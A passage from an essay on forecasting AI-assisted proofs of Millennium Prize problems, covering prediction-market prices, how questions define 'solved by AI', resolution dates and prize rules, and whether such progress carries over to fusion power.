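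Stale entries cannot explain everything. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of the best-informed people in the world, suggested 2050 about a month before the proof, when much of the evidence was already public. He had said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution seems to need a new kind of mathematics.

Private information also matters. According to Alpöge, the general proof was finished on 16 November, four days before the public heard of it. Forecasters outside a small circle could not have known this, and even a perfect reading of the public evidence would have given a low probability to that week.

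However, the question itself can be a clue to the answer. Someone asked Claude to forecast whether an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis would succeed within 40 days. Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated", though a median proof date of 2035 would have implied about 0.9%. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was ignoring the possibility that the person asked because a proof already existed. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a proof is about to come out, and that people are 100 times as likely to ask the question if one is. Being asked should then raise the chance to about one in three.

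### From too slow to too fast

After the Riemann proof, forecasters did connect the problems. On a real-money market, the price of P versus NP being settled before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week, at least a 19-fold increase in the odds. The Riemann proof alone would justify that increase only if such a proof were at least 19 times as likely in futures where P versus NP is settled before 2028 as in futures where it is not.

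Mowshowitz thinks that 5% had been too low and that the jump was an overreaction. The market gave a 16% chance to a verified solution within the next 37 days. If that rate had continued, the chance before 2028 would have been about 85%, so traders must have expected the rate to drop sharply after December. That pattern makes more sense if they suspected that somebody already had a proof than if they had only concluded that AI was better at mathematics than they had thought.

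A surprising solution can also mean that the problem was easier than people believed. To the extent that this explains the Riemann proof, the proof gives little information about P versus NP. Häggström considers this explanation mostly a way to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion, and cites a reply from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that more efficient AI methods might also turn out to be easier to find than expected.

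### What counts as "solved by AI"

Alpöge describes a collaboration in which he brought together two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work towards the right case, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres reports that the work took months of repeated, expert-guided effort. The 38% forecast on the Metaculus question scores −0.97 if the question's administrators decide that AI solved the next problem and −0.48 if they decide that it did not.

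Other questions set different requirements for how much of the work the AI must do. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*, which stood at 50% in February 2026, requires the AI to produce the complete argument by itself, with no new mathematical insights from people. Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* would have resolved YES even if a human had found the proof and an AI had only written it out.

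The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case than the Riemann one. OpenAI's agents worked largely on their own, but the company's researchers passed ideas between groups of agents. One researcher, Dan Roberts, compared this to a bumble bee "cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Even if the agents produced every idea, the researchers may have needed mathematical judgement to choose which ones to pass on.

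Buckmaster also asked whether the model could have learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, though he said he was accusing nobody. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped to improve its models, then told reporters that prompts from the last two months could not have influenced the system. Outsiders cannot check either statement, so a forecasting question that excludes human insight depends on facts about training data that only OpenAI knows.

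Separate outcomes for people, AI and collaboration help a little. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* had four:

| Outcome | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People without significant AI help | 3% | 1.7% |
| AI model | 3% | 3% |
| Collaboration | 8% | 20% |
| No proof | 86% | 75% |

If the February forecast resolves as a collaboration, it scores ln 0.20 = −1.6. But Manifold's rules also require publication in a prestigious journal after peer review. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and no journal has ever reviewed anything that long. If none publishes it before the deadline, the market could resolve to "no proof", and the same forecast would score −0.3 even though computers have checked the whole proof.

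### The date of a solution

A question writer could defend several dates for the Riemann proof, including the day Alpöge and Claude finished it, the day it was released and the day it was certified. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* uses the public release date. This rule is clear, but it favors whoever publishes fastest. Under the same rule, OpenAI was first on Navier–Stokes, although Buckmaster and Alpöge started work on it before OpenAI did. Their stronger solution came out on 20 November.

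The prize will take much longer. Its rules require publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, then at least two years' wait and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026). For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between Grigori Perelman's first paper and the award. In its December *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute defended this unhurried process and said that "rigorous human understanding" of the Riemann proof was still to come.

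Traders seem to have overlooked these rules. In June 2026 Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* showed a 13% chance of an award before 2028. Because of the two-year wait, that would have required a solution published before 2026, and mathematicians had accepted no such solution. The contract also excludes counterexamples unless its terms say otherwise, so an award for Navier–Stokes might not count, because the solution there is a case in which the equations fail.

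The institute's rules let it recommend that a prize include the author of earlier work on which a solution depends. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted this rule and imagined the Navier–Stokes prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Forecasting questions on whether an AI will solve the problem and whether an AI will win the prize could therefore have opposite answers.

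### From proofs to power plants

The Riemann hypothesis had an exact formal statement before anyone proved it, and volunteers confirmed the proof in about a day. Nobody can confirm event B until somebody builds a fusion plant. Mathematical attempts can also run in parallel. OpenAI could set 10,000 agents to work on a problem and lose only computing time if they failed, but a fusion company cannot build 10,000 reactors to see which one works.

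A result about equations does not necessarily hold for the physical systems they describe. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so the blow-up that the agents found cannot happen in a pipe or engine. Even if an AI solved the equations for plasma perfectly, engineers would still have to find out how their magnets and walls behave.

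People disagree about how far AI's mathematical ability will spread to other fields. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI itself. Williams suggests that the methods may not reach far beyond mathematics and coding. Both could be right about fusion, because AI could test a magnet design thousands of times in simulation but could test the plant only after it is built.

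A forecaster who learned from 2026 to expect sudden results could expect fusion too early. The Riemann proof came 73 days after the Navier–Stokes solution, but even if AI designed a fusion plant instantly, engineers would still need years to build it.
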